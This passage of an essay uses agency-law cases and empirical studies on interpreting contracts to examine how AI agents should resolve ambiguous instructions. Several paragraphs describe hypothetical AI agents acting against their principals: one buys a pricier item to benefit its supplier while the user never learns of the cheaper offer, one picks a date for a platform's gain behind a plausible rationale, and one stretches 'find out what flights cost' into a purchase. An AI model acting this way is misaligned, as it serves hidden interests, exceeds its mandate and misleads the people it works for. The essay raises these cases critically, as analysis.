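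Majeed was a poor person to ask, because he could only guess what Weiss wanted and he had 150 tons of oil to sell. His guess was correct, but it gave Bonas no reason to accept anything, since a buyer still has to decide whether to take a renewed offer. Weiss's refusal came only a day after his cable reached Bonas, so asking London would probably have delayed the deal by about a day.

### Why Weiss had to pay

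Bertram, with the other judge agreeing, held that the contract bound Weiss, and gave three separate grounds.

Bertram relied first on apparent authority. He asked whether a reasonable businessman in Majeed's place would have accepted Bonas's assurance that he was acting for Weiss. Weiss had called Bonas "our representative" and "our Madras house". Weiss also knew that Bonas used notepaper headed "Samuel Weiss & Co.", and Bonas had visited Colombo on Weiss's behalf. Weiss objected that he and Majeed had concluded their earlier deals directly, and that no bargain was complete until both had confirmed it. Bertram replied that there had been only two such deals, and that Majeed had since started making offers through Bonas.

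Bertram also relied on *Ireland v. Livingston*, but he had to extend it. He accepted that the cable was not ambiguous. Read strictly, it contained no instruction to accept an offer. But cables are short and readers must fill in the rest, and he thought Bonas could reasonably infer that he was to accept the offer if Majeed renewed it. Bertram acknowledged that this took the principle "a step further", but he called the step "a logical" one.

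The remaining ground was ratification, which means adopting an unauthorised act afterwards. Weiss had taken the 48 tons and accounted for them to Majeed at the contract price. He claimed that he had received the oil under no contract, but Bertram did not accept this.

The extension of *Ireland v. Livingston* is the weakest of these. Under the original rule, an agent chooses between meanings the words can have, but Bonas added an instruction. An AI agent that reasoned this way could turn "Ask the caterer about the 12th" into "Book the caterer for the 12th if they're free", and "Find out what the flights cost" into a purchase.

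The facts also gave weak support to an argument that Bonas honestly inferred permission to buy. He had said he did not know what the cable meant. He knew he had made up the offer Weiss wanted renewed, and he still asked Weiss to confirm the purchase. Under section 2.02, a court might well decide that a reasonable person in his position, who owed Weiss a duty of loyalty, would not have understood the cable as permission to buy. Apparent authority and ratification were each enough to bind Weiss, so the result did not depend on the extension, and later courts have little reason to treat the extension as settled.

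Majeed also did not rely on any particular reading of the cable. He bought the oil before Bonas had seen the cable, because Bonas had pressured him. People may likewise spend money because of an AI agent's own messages, whatever the principal wrote. If the agent had told the caterer on Monday that the dinner was "almost certainly" on the 12th, the caterer's decision to spend €1,800 would be due more to that message than to Dana's.

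### What carries over to AI agents

*AI Agents and the Law*, by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, makes the most direct comparison between these rules and software. It compares actual authority to the specification of an AI system's task. Neither can cover every case in advance, so the law fills the gaps with implied authority, the part of actual authority that an agent reasonably infers.

In their example, a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m., but doesn't name a carrier. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the agent has good reason to doubt the cheaper service, it may choose the more expensive one. But if it spends $150, it exceeds its authority, and a human agent would have to pay the extra $50.

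In AI research, the corresponding problem is an incomplete objective, a goal that does not rule out everything the system's designers would object to. The dead cobras are an example. Riedl and Desai treat value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, as computer science's way of filling such gaps. They point out that training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at inferring what users leave unsaid. But the right inference can change with circumstances. An agent that buys groceries might reasonably assume that it should get everything at the best price. After an outbreak of bird flu, even the best price for eggs may be more than the user would pay, and the agent has to decide what to do.

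The comparison with human agents is less reassuring about loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that has to buy an item for less than $500. It finds one for $425 but buys an identical one for $450 because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with the seller. The user got the item within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

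An ambiguous instruction makes such disloyalty harder to detect. If a booking platform supplied Dana's agent and earned more from the venue on 12 June, the agent could choose the 12th for the platform's benefit and give a good linguistic reason for it. Section 2.02 would not allow that, but the company could object only if it knew about the platform's interest.

Courts also have difficulty establishing whether an agent was honest. The rule in *Ireland v. Livingston* protects an agent that honestly adopted its reading, but in *Majeed v. Weiss* neither side called Bonas as a witness, so the judges inferred what he had believed from his cables and letters. An AI agent's explanation of why it chose 12 June may not describe what actually caused the choice. The company should therefore have the agent record, before it acts, the evidence it found and the reading it adopted, so that a later explanation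 can be compared with the record.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes an instruction that leaves much more than a date open. A user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying which platforms the agent may use, whether it must report back or seek consent along the way, or whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. Kolt expects the common law of agency to supply principles for such questions, but he argues that governing AI agents will also take new technical and legal infrastructure.

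*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for using the law in this way. It defines "legal alignment" as designing AI systems to act in line with legal rules, principles and methods. One approach is to have a system follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human, whether or not they actually apply. Another is to borrow lawyers' methods of interpreting texts, including canons of construction and reasoning from earlier cases, for situations that no rule clearly covers. Section 2.02 would be useful for both approaches because it is a legal rule about interpretation.

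Their main argument for this is legitimacy. In a democracy, legal rules ideally come from public and accountable processes, whereas AI companies mostly write their own policies for how their systems behave. The argument is somewhat weaker for the rules here, because judges developed the rule in *Ireland v. Livingston* case by case in commercial disputes, and a private institute wrote the Restatement, which courts are free to ignore. But these rules have experience in their favour. Judges have applied the *Livingston* rule to real losses since 1872, with lawyers on both sides looking for its faults.

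### The objection that software is a tool

This law may not apply to AI agents, because none of it is about software. If an AI agent is only its user's instrument, the company itself confirms the venue, as someone who fills in an order form on a website places the order. A court would then have no agent's authority to examine and no agent to protect under *Ireland v. Livingston*. *AI Agents and the Law* also stresses that a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control, which software does not do.

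Proponents of legal alignment reply that a company can still instruct its AI agent to follow section 2.02 as a standard of conduct, or a developer can train a model to do so, without anyone having to decide whether the software is legally an agent. Legislators have also begun to compare AI conduct with human conduct. Kolt and colleagues note that recent laws in California and New York on advanced AI models cover conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

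This reply works well for the parts of the law that guide an agent before it acts. Developers can build software that looks for the meaning the principal is known to attach to the words, reads them in context and refuses to exploit a gap, and they can test whether it does. The reply works less well for the parts that allocate losses. When a human agent has reasonably misread an instruction, *Ireland v. Livingston* determines whether the agent or the principal pays. An AI agent has no money, so the loss has to fall on the company, the developer, the platform or the caterer, and a rule about reasonable readings does not help to choose between them.

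Software that merely adopts the rule also faces no penalty. The human agent who spent $150 on the mail is likely to be more careful after paying the extra $50, but any care the software takes has to come from its training, its instructions and the people who check its work.

The standard is also hard to apply to AI agents. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems, and "honestly" may not either. Even "a reasonable person in the agent's position" is unclear when the agent can search ten years of company email in a minute but has never met Dana. If we judge the agent as we would a human assistant, we will probably expect too little searching and may assume it knows Dana better than it does.

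Finally, courts developed these rules for agents who make mistakes one at a time. If Bonas misread a cable, the mistake affected one London merchant. Thousands of companies may use the same AI model, and if it tends to read "next Friday" as the nearer date, it could make the same mistake for many of them in the same week. Each choice might be reasonable by the standard of *Ireland v. Livingston*, but the developer could have found the pattern by testing the model before companies used it.

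## How well people and language models judge what was meant

The agent should choose 12 June only if the probability that Dana meant it is above about 63%, or about 93% if the agent counts only the company's money. Experiments with people, and more recently with language models, give some idea of how far to trust the agent's estimate of that probability.

### Why people miss the other reading

False consensus bias is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own views or choices. In an early experiment, students who preferred brown bread to white thought that 52% of students would choose brown, while those who preferred white thought only 37% would.

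In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson looked for the same bias in people reading insurance contracts. They recruited 120 people from the queue at a concession stand in a park and gave each person one of two stories. In one, workers fell ill after breathing contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, blasting at a ski lodge damaged a nearby house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. People answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide", then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The researchers later put the same questions to 64 judges at a conference. The table leaves out people who answered "can't decide".

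| Readers and question | Answer | Share who gave it | Their average estimate of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, pollution | Yes | 45% | 61% |
| Public, pollution | No | 42% | 63% |
| Public, earth movement | Yes | 40% | 67% |
| Public, earth movement | No | 40% | 63% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12% | 70% |
| Judges, pollution | No | 61% | 69% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 23% | 71% |
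| Judges, earth movement | No | 71% | 73% |

Every group thought that between 60% and 75% of people agreed with it, whatever the true figure. The judges who found no earth movement were nearly right, but only because they were in the majority. Wanting a particular result does not explain the bias. For half of the public, "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer did not, but this made no significant difference.

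The bias is also hard to remove. In *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, Proto and Sgroi (2011) found the bias in an experiment with incentives. Solan and colleagues cite earlier work in which warning people about the bias did not reduce it.

This helps to explain why the caterer and the sales lead both paid without checking. Each probably assumed that nearly everyone would read "next Friday" as they did. However, the insurance questions were about borderline cases, which are closer to vagueness than to ambiguity. Solan and colleagues note that people easily recognise an ambiguity like the two ships named Peerless once someone points it out. The caterer would probably accept that "next Friday" can mean the 5th, but had no reason to think about it before paying.

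The researchers advise judges to rely more on disagreement among readers than on any one reader's confidence when deciding whether a text is ambiguous. The two payments reflect such a disagreement, so the agent should take the ambiguity seriously even if one reading seems obvious to it.

### Recovering terms hidden from real contracts

Testing whether readers are right is harder than testing whether they agree, because it requires a known answer. *Generative Gap Filling*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, provides one by hiding a term in a signed contract and asking readers to predict it.

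The first experiment used three contracts from court files. One let a talent agency keep its commission on a rapper's concert even if the concert did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the reason. The researchers hid that clause and invented a dispute in which the rapper cancels after a fall. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers about whether the agency should get its commission, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The other two contracts involved an injured worker who settled a claim without telling his lawyers, and a tea company that predicted it would need extra bottles and then refused to take them.

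The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run twenty times. The public chose correctly 55% of the time, the law students did slightly better, and the lawyers and judges scored 59%. The models averaged 88%, and individual models ranged from 70% to 100%.

The models' advantage varied a lot between contracts. On the concert contract, the public scored 32% and the leading models more than 90%. On the bottle contract, the models did no better than the public or the students. The lawyers did worse, mostly because they assumed the tea company would owe money only for signed purchase orders. That is a common arrangement, but these parties had agreed that a forecast was enough.

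A follow-up question asked what price the bottle maker could charge. None of the 84 model runs that had answered the main question correctly got this one right. In 81 of them, the model chose the contract price stated prominently in the first section, although the hidden clause set the price differently.

Arbel and Hoffman then tested whether the models were using the contract or only their knowledge of typical deals. The models' accuracy fell to 60% when the researchers rewrote each contract to favour the other side. Given only the contract's title, the models scored 68%. They did as well as before on the worker's fee agreement and the bottle contract, but barely better than chance on the concert contract. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the contract's wording.

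In a larger test, the six models read 119 commercial contracts, mostly filed with the American securities regulator in 2026, and recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time. They are unlikely to have memorised the answers, since two of the models had training data ending in August 2025 and did as well on the 112 contracts filed after that as they did overall. Accuracy was highest for standard documents (98% for promissory notes) and lowest for clauses that parties tend to negotiate individually (61% for indemnification, where one side promises to cover the other's losses).

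These results are encouraging for an AI agent, but the task differs from Dana's case. The models had to supply a missing term, whereas the agent has to choose between two meanings of a phrase. The parties had also agreed on every hidden term, so there was always a right answer, but Dana's message may not have one.

### People with unusual wishes

The 87% average combines 94% accuracy on clauses that followed the usual market or legal rule with 60% on clauses where the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman had a language model sort the 119 clauses into these two groups. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a convention. One of the five let a company transfer its licence to anyone without asking the licensor.

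The classification is only suggestive, since experts might disagree about what is usual, but the models also scored 60% on the rewritten contracts. Arbel and Hoffman point out that this is still higher than the score of any group of people they tested. The comparison is loose because no people read the 119 contracts, and the lawyers scored almost the same, 59%, on the original three.

The fall matters because an agent's job is to carry out its own principal's wishes, including the unusual ones. Suppose most companies hold a supplier dinner on the last day of a conference, but Dana prefers to wait a week so that the suppliers have time to read the company's proposals. If the conference ends on 5 June, a model that relies on what companies usually do will wrongly favour the 5th over the 12th, even though it can give a sensible reason for its choice.

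The agent will probably also be too confident, because nothing in Dana's sentence shows that Dana is unusual. In Dana's case, a probability of 94% would be just above both thresholds for choosing 12 June, while 60% would be below both. An agent that uses the average of 87% for everyone will be too cautious with conventional principals and too bold with unconventional ones.

Dana's own earlier messages would be a better guide than what companies usually do. Arbel and Hoffman similarly warn that in one-off deals between people who do not share the majority's usage, a method based on the text could easily miss the social context and get the answer wrong. One of their examples is the dispute over "chicken" between the Swiss importer and the New York seller.

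### How often models agree with each other

Different companies' agents may run on different models, so it also matters whether models read the same words the same way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 56 rules adapted from the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Five other language models read real conversations between people and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule.

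The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and rises as their answers become more evenly divided. If *q* is the share of judges who give a particular answer, entropy is the sum of −*q* log₂ *q* over all the answers. Suppose five models read Dana's message:

| Models choosing 12 June | Models choosing 5 June | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.72 |
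| 3 | 2 | 0.97 |

With two possible answers, the maximum is 1, for an even split.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a few, including a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, the models usually chose the broad reading, although this varied with the rule and the model.

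He and colleagues then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and told all the judges to use the same method of interpretation. They tried twelve methods, including reading the rule narrowly and reading it broadly. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges were not given a method. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about the rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

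The researchers also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules. One rule said that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and the revised version said that they must not "promote or condone" it. Average entropy, this time for one judge model using each of the twelve methods, fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but a reply that describes torture neutrally seems to comply with the new rule and not the old one. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments do not guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

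A company could get the same kind of consistency by telling all its agents to count "next Friday" from the current week. They would then all read Dana's message as 12 June, and they would all be wrong if Dana counts from the current day.

### Objections to asking a model what words mean

The main critics of using models as interpreters write about courts, where an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, has asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. Arbel and Hoffman argued in an earlier article that models could help courts read contracts.

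In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply that this use of models has two problems, one of which is reliability. They examined the supporters' examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could change the answer, sometimes enough to change who won the case. They compare such results to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

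They also object that even a perfectly consistent method might measure the wrong thing. A very large survey of cereal eaters could give a stable figure for the temperature of the sun, but it would only show what those people believe. Likewise, a model's predictions about text may not match what the relevant speakers and listeners understand by the words.

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025), Waldon, Schneider and colleagues advise judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. In their tests, very slight changes in the wording of a question, which a judge might make unintentionally, led to opposite answers. They also dispute the assumptions that a chatbot's training data reflects natural language use and that its makers optimise it to make correct statements about ordinary language. They would still let judges use a model to look for arguments the judges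 have overlooked. An AI agent could follow this advice by listing the evidence for each date before choosing one, and by checking whether its answer changes when it considers 5 June first.

Jonathan Choi, another legal scholar, objects that models' judgments depend heavily on the wording of the question, the choice of model and the way researchers process its output. Arbel and Hoffman, who disagree with Choi, recalculated the results for one model on five legal questions, each with 2,000 different wordings. By their count, the model's answer changed in at most 3% of the wordings for two questions, in 2% to 9% for another, and in 28% to 52% for the remaining two. They point out that all five questions came from hard appeals. Most instructions to an agent are much easier to interpret, but one that has already led two people to pay for different dates may be closer to the hard cases.

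They also argue that people are no more consistent than models, citing another part of Choi's study in which both answered questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. They calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, and the three models' answers were 20 to 24 points away. This suggests that models vary about as much as people on such questions. It is a partial defence against Choi's criticism, but it does not show that either people or models are reliable.

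*Generative Gap Filling* mainly replies to the objection, made by Grimmelmann and colleagues, that no experiment could show that a model's interpretations were correct, because nobody has access to the truth about legal meaning. Hidden contract terms provide a right answer, so the reply succeeds, but only for terms that the parties agreed on. The objection also has less force against an agent than against a court, because the agent can often find out later what its principal meant.

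### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Accuracy is how often a reader is right. Agreement is how often different readers give the same answer, or how often one reader gives the same answer to rephrased versions of a question. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match results. For example, about 70% of the readings to which a well-calibrated agent gives a 70% probability turn out to be correct.

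An agent can have one of these qualities without the others. The company's agents would agree completely if they all counted from the current week, even if they were all wrong about Dana. An agent that gave 50% to each of two readings every time would be perfectly calibrated, but those probabilities would not help it choose.

| Study | Accuracy | Agreement | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solan and colleagues | No | Yes, among people | Only of people's estimates of how many others agree with them |
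| *Generative Gap Filling* | Yes | Yes, between models | No |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes, between models | No |

The tests that reword a question, including Choi's, measure a model's agreement with itself.

Agreement can still be evidence of accuracy. In the test with 119 contracts, all six models gave the same answer on 89, and that answer was right for 87. On the other 30 contracts, a model's answer was right only about 57% of the time. An agent could therefore consult several models and treat disagreement as a sign that the instruction may be misread. But the models tended to fail on the same contracts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Both unanimous mistakes involved clauses that reversed a convention, so agreement is weakest as evidence when the principal may want something unusual.

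The agent's calculation depends on calibration, where the evidence for models is weakest. Arbel and Hoffman imagine a lawyer telling a court that a model gives one reading of a contract a probability of 87%, but their experiments scored the answers that models chose and did not test whether readings given 87% are right 87% of the time. Choi measured a model's confidence in two ways. For one question, Arbel and Hoffman calculated that the model's verdict would change in at least 28% of the wordings by one measure and in at most 3.5% by the other. A model's stated probability may therefore depend heavily on how someone obtains it.

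A company can measure its agent's calibration by having the agent record a probability for each reading before it asks what the principal meant, then comparing these probabilities with the answers. Suppose the agent has given a 70% probability to 50 readings and only 30 of them were correct. It should then lower its 70% estimates to about 60%, which would change its choice in Dana's case if it counts everyone's money. At 70%, the expected cost is €3,500 for 12 June and €3,900 for 5 June. At 60%, it is €3,800 for 12 June and €3,600 for 5 June.

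Such a record would mostly cover instructions the agent asked about, so it would reveal least about those the agent was too confident to question. The company could correct for this by randomly sampling those instructions and asking the people who wrote them whether the agent had understood.

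## When the agent should ask

An agent that is unsure what its principal meant can often ask, and English law sometimes requires it to. The fullest recent account of that duty comes from a case about a bank. A bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes payments on the customer's instructions.

### The duty to clarify

In *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)*, Lord Leggatt (2023), writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, explained when a bank has to use judgment. Most of its work leaves no room for judgment. If a customer with enough money tells the bank to pay £500 into a certain account, it must do so promptly. The duty to take reasonable care applies only where the bank has some latitude. For example, if the instruction doesn't say how to transfer the money, the bank must choose a method carefully. The duty also applies when the instruction doesn't make clear what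 the bank should do.

Leggatt started from the rule on unclear instructions in *Ireland v. Livingston*, which protects an agent that honestly and reasonably adopts one meaning. He added that the agent must also be reasonable in relying on that meaning without checking, and quoted Lord Justice Robert Goff's test from *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Goff thought it understandable that agents expect to act on their instructions "without more". But he said that if an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", it may well be right for the agent to ask the principal to clarify it first, "if time permits", especially when modern communications are available.

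Dana's agent meets all of these conditions on Tuesday morning. It has noticed both readings, it can message Dana in a second, and the venue will hold the booking until 17:00. Some agents have less time. *Fortis Bank S.A /N.V & Anor v Indian Overseas Bank* quotes Sir John Donaldson, an earlier judge, on banks that must check a seller's documents before paying. Donaldson said such a bank could interpret an ambiguous mandate in any reasonable way, but had to accept or reject the documents promptly.

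Goff's test did not decide the case in which he stated it. According to Lloyd's Law Reports (1983), Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore under a letter of credit, a bank's undertaking to pay the seller once it receives certain documents. After hearing that the ship and its cargo were lost, the buyers obtained an Indian court order stopping their bank from paying. A second bank had already paid the sellers and wanted its money back. The second bank won because the buyers' bank had told it unequivocally that it was entitled to act and would be paid. Courts have used the test since. A summary by barristers, 39 Essex Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud* (2023), lists *Patel v Standard Chartered Bank* (2001) as a case that applied it.

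A bank that carries out a patently ambiguous order without trying to clarify it breaches its duty of care. Leggatt added that the bank acts outside its mandate, the authority the customer has given it, and so cannot take the money from the customer's account. He compared such a bank to one that ignores indications of fraud by someone who signs for the customer. In those fraud cases, a customer who only wants the payment back does not have to prove that an inquiry would have uncovered the fraud. If the same is true of ambiguous orders, an agent that failed to ask could not defend itself by arguing that Dana would not have replied anyway.

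### A telegram with the wrong cheque number

Courts can agree on this duty and still disagree about how much doubt should prompt a question. In the 1920s Hilton, a customer of Westminster Bank, telegraphed the bank not to pay a cheque he had written. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque.

In *Westminster Bank Ltd v Hilton*, the name and amount in Hilton's instruction suggested that he meant one cheque, but the number suggested another. Either was possible, because people sometimes write a second cheque to the same person for the same sum when the first goes missing. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have realised Hilton might have made a mistake and asked him before paying. The House of Lords disagreed. It did not doubt that the bank owed Hilton a duty of care, but held that the bank had not broken it. Lord Atkinson described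 a cheque as a principal's order to an agent to pay out the principal's money.

Hilton's telegram was clear on its face, and the doubt arose only when someone compared it with the cheque, so this was closer to a latent ambiguity. The Court of Appeal's approach therefore suggests that facts outside an instruction can also give an agent reason to ask.

Software can hide such conflicts. In *Remfor Industries v. Bank of Montreal*, a Canadian case reported in 1979, a company asked its bank to stop a cheque and gave the cheque's number, date and payee, but said the amount was $10,800 instead of $10,853. The bank's computer raised an alert only if the amount matched exactly, so the bank certified the cheque almost three weeks later. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that the bank's internal procedure did not excuse it when the customer had supplied such precise details.

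An English court was more forgiving in *Tidal Energy Ltd v Bank of Scotland Plc* (2014). Tidal told its bank to pay a supplier and gave the supplier's correct name, but the account number and sort code belonged to someone else. The receiving bank followed normal practice and did not compare the name with the number, and the other account holder withdrew the money. The majority of the Court of Appeal treated the case as a question of what the payment form meant, and found for Tidal's bank. *Banking practice, clearing house rules and a payment gone wrong* objects that Tidal could not have known about this practice, that it benefited only the banks, and that banks had the technology to match names with numbers.

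An AI agent can make such comparisons at almost no cost. Asking about a conflict costs more, because it takes up someone else's time.

### When the duty does not apply

Mrs Philipp lost her case against Barclays because her instructions were clear. Fraudsters had persuaded her and her husband to move most of their savings to "safe accounts", and in March 2018 she told the bank to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates in two payments. She argued that the bank should not have made the payments if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The judge, Lord Leggatt, held that the bank had nothing to clarify. She had meant to make the payments, although she would not have made them had she known the truth, and it was not the bank's business to judge whether they were wise.

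Likewise, if Dana had named a date, the agent would have nothing to clarify, but it might still have to tell Dana something Dana didn't know. Leggatt discussed an Australian judge's example of a carrier who is told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. The judge reasoned that a bank should not carry out an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customer would not want it carried out if they knew what the bank knows. Leggatt left open whether that is the right test, but said it only makes sense when the agent knows something the principal does not. Barclays did not know more than Mrs Philipp about the size and destination of her payments, but Dana's agent may well know more than Dana about the flights and the staff.

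Judges have also worried about requiring too many inquiries. In a case about a solicitor who gambled with his firm's money, Lord Justice May thought that banks should rarely delay a cheque to make inquiries, because they handle so many every day. The trial judge had accepted that a bank need not act as "an amateur detective" and that unease alone is no reason to withhold payment. But Lord Justice Parker thought the bank should consider whether there was a "serious or real possibility" of fraud, even if fraud was not probable. If the same standard applied to ambiguity, a 30% chance that Dana meant the other date would be more than enough reason for the agent to ask.

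In the leading case on such frauds, Mr Justice Steyn listed facts that may affect what a bank should do, including the amount involved, the need for speed, anything unusual about the payment, and how the bank could make inquiries. An agent can quantify most of these.

### What an answer is worth

The value of an answer is the expected cost of the best action without it, minus the expected cost with it. Decision theorists call this the value of information. If *s* stands for what Dana meant, *a* for the date the agent confirms, P(*s*) for the probability of each meaning and *c*(*a*, *s*) for the cost, then:

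Value = minₐ Σₛ P(*s*) *c*(*a*, *s*) − Σₛ P(*s*) minₐ *c*(*a*, *s*)

In the first term, the agent has to choose one date for both possible meanings. In the second, it learns what Dana meant and then chooses the cheapest date for that meaning. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that Dana meant 12 June and counts everyone's losses:

| What the agent does | Cost if Dana meant 5 June (30%) | Cost if Dana meant 12 June (70%) | Expected cost |
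|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 5 June | €1,800 | €4,800 | €3,900 |
| Confirms 12 June | €5,600 | €2,600 | €3,500 |
| Acts on a correct answer | €1,800 | €2,600 | €2,360 |

Without an answer, the agent should confirm 12 June, so the answer is worth €3,500 − €2,360 = €1,140. The answer changes the agent's choice only if Dana meant 5 June, which has a 30% chance of being true. In that case the change saves €5,600 − €1,800 = €3,800, and 30% of €3,800 is also €1,140.

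If nobody had paid anything yet, the answer would be worth €900 (30% of €3,000). The payments add €240 because wrongly guessing 12 June now wastes the flights instead of the cheaper catering staff.

Reliance can also make an answer less valuable. If only the caterer had paid, a wrong guess of 12 June would cost €3,000, while moving the dinner to the 5th would waste the €1,800. The answer would then save only €1,200 when it changed the agent's choice, and would be worth €360. If the flights had cost €5,000, confirming 5 June would be cheaper whichever date Dana meant, so learning which one Dana meant would be worth nothing by this formula. Dana might still want the 12th for reasons that aren't in the table, so the agent should ask which date Dana wants now rather than which date Dana meant on Monday.

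The value also depends on how sure the agent is:

| Probability that Dana meant 12 June | Best date without an answer | Value of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 June | €220 |
| 30% | 5 June | €660 |
| 50% | 5 June | €1,100 |
| 63% | About equal | About €1,390 |
| 70% | 12 June | €1,140 |
| 90% | 12 June | €380 |
| 99% | 12 June | €38 |

An answer is most valuable at about 63%, where the two dates have the same expected cost, rather than at 50%, where the agent is least sure what Dana meant. Even at 99%, it is worth more than the minute Dana would take to reply. Overconfidence is expensive because an agent that gives 99% to a reading that deserves 70% will value the answer at €38 instead of €1,140, and may not ask.

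Leaving out the caterer's loss makes the answer worth much less. At 70%, confirming 5 June would have an expected cost to the company of €2,100, and acting on a correct answer would cost €1,820, so the answer would be worth only €280. An agent that ignores other people's losses will therefore sometimes have less reason to ask. Asking is still worthwhile in this case, because a short message costs far less than €280.

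These figures assume that Dana replies. If there is a 50% chance of a reply before the deadline and waiting is free, asking is worth half of €1,140, or €570. If no reply comes, the agent confirms 12 June as it would have done anyway. If the sales lead is likely to spend another €200 on hotel rooms the company cannot use while the agent waits, the agent should subtract that from the €570. It could also ask the sales lead not to book anything else for now.

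### Whom to ask

Other people may be easier to reach than Dana. Suppose a colleague who helped plan the dinner is certain to reply and gives the right date nine times out of ten. The agent would confirm whichever date the colleague named, and its expected cost would be €2,628. The colleague's answer is therefore worth €872, compared with €570 for a 50% chance of hearing from Dana. The agent can ask both. It should treat the colleague's answer only as evidence of what Dana meant, because the colleague may have no right to decide.

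The caterer and the sales lead are poor judges of what Dana meant. Each has already paid for one of the dates, so each will probably repeat the reading that led to the payment. Asking them what Dana meant would be similar to Bonas's mistake in *Majeed v. Weiss*, where Bonas asked the seller of the oil what the buyer's cable meant. But the caterer or the sales lead may have useful evidence, such as a message in which Dana named the date, and the agent can ask to see it.

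The people who relied on the instruction are the right ones to ask about their own costs. The table assumes that neither payment is recoverable, but the agent only believes this and could be wrong. If the caterer can move the staff to 5 June without charge, the expected cost of confirming 5 June falls from €3,900 to €2,100, while that of confirming 12 June stays at €3,500. The agent should then switch to 5 June, saving €1,400. If there is a 50% chance that the caterer can do this, asking is worth €700, which is again more than the value of a 50% chance of a reply from Dana.

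The agent should ask the sales lead whether the airline allows changes, what they would cost and when the offer ends. If it asks a vague question such as "Are the flights flexible?", the sales lead may say yes without mentioning a €900 fee.

The agent should ask the venue to extend the hold. If an extension until the next morning would raise the chance of Dana replying in time from 50% to 90%, it would be worth 40% of €1,140, or €456. The agent should also ask the venue whether the other date is free and what it would cost to cancel. It can send all these messages at once, because none of them depends on Dana's reply.

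Messages to outsiders need careful wording, because people may rely on them. The agent could write to the caterer: "I'm checking the date of the supplier dinner. Could you move the staff you've booked from 12 June to 5 June? If so, what would it cost, and when would you need to know? I'm not confirming either date yet." Without the last sentence, the caterer might cancel the staff for the 12th.

### How to word the question

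Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each of the two payments to check that she had made the request and wanted to proceed, and both times she said yes. The calls established that the instruction was hers but did not uncover the fraud, because she sincerely wanted to make the payments. A question can correct a misunderstanding only if it brings out the fact on which the two people differ.

"Can you confirm next Friday for the supplier dinner?" fails in this way. Dana would say yes whichever date Dana had in mind, and the agent would know no more than before. "Can you confirm 12 June?" is better, but Dana might glance at it and agree without noticing that it names the wrong Friday. The agent should give both dates and explain what follows from each. For example:

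> On Monday you asked me to move the supplier dinner to "next Friday". Did you mean Friday 5 June or Friday 12 June? The caterer has paid €1,800 for staff on the 12th, and the sales lead has paid €2,600 for guests' flights for the 5th. As far as I know, neither can get the money back. Does this change which date you want? I have to confirm the venue by 17:00 today. If I haven't heard from you by 16:30, I'll confirm the 12th.

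The agent asks for a fact in the first paragraph, and Dana can answer without reading further. The agent gives both the weekday and the date, so Dana doesn't have to work out which Friday is which. It asks Dana to reply with the date because an answer such as "yes" or "Friday's fine" wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

The second paragraph gives Dana information that perhaps only the agent has. On the reasoning in the Australian case, this information is the most likely to change what a principal wants. The paragraph also lets the agent learn what Dana wants now separately from what Dana originally meant. If Dana replies, "I meant the 5th, but let's do the 12th," the agent should confirm the 12th, but it should not later use the reply as evidence that Dana uses "next Friday" for the later date.

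If the agent asks both questions in one message, knowing about the payments may influence what Dana remembers meaning. An agent with plenty of time could ask about the meaning first and mention the payments after Dana replies. But when the deadline is the same day, Dana might not answer a second message, and Dana needs to know about the payments before deciding.

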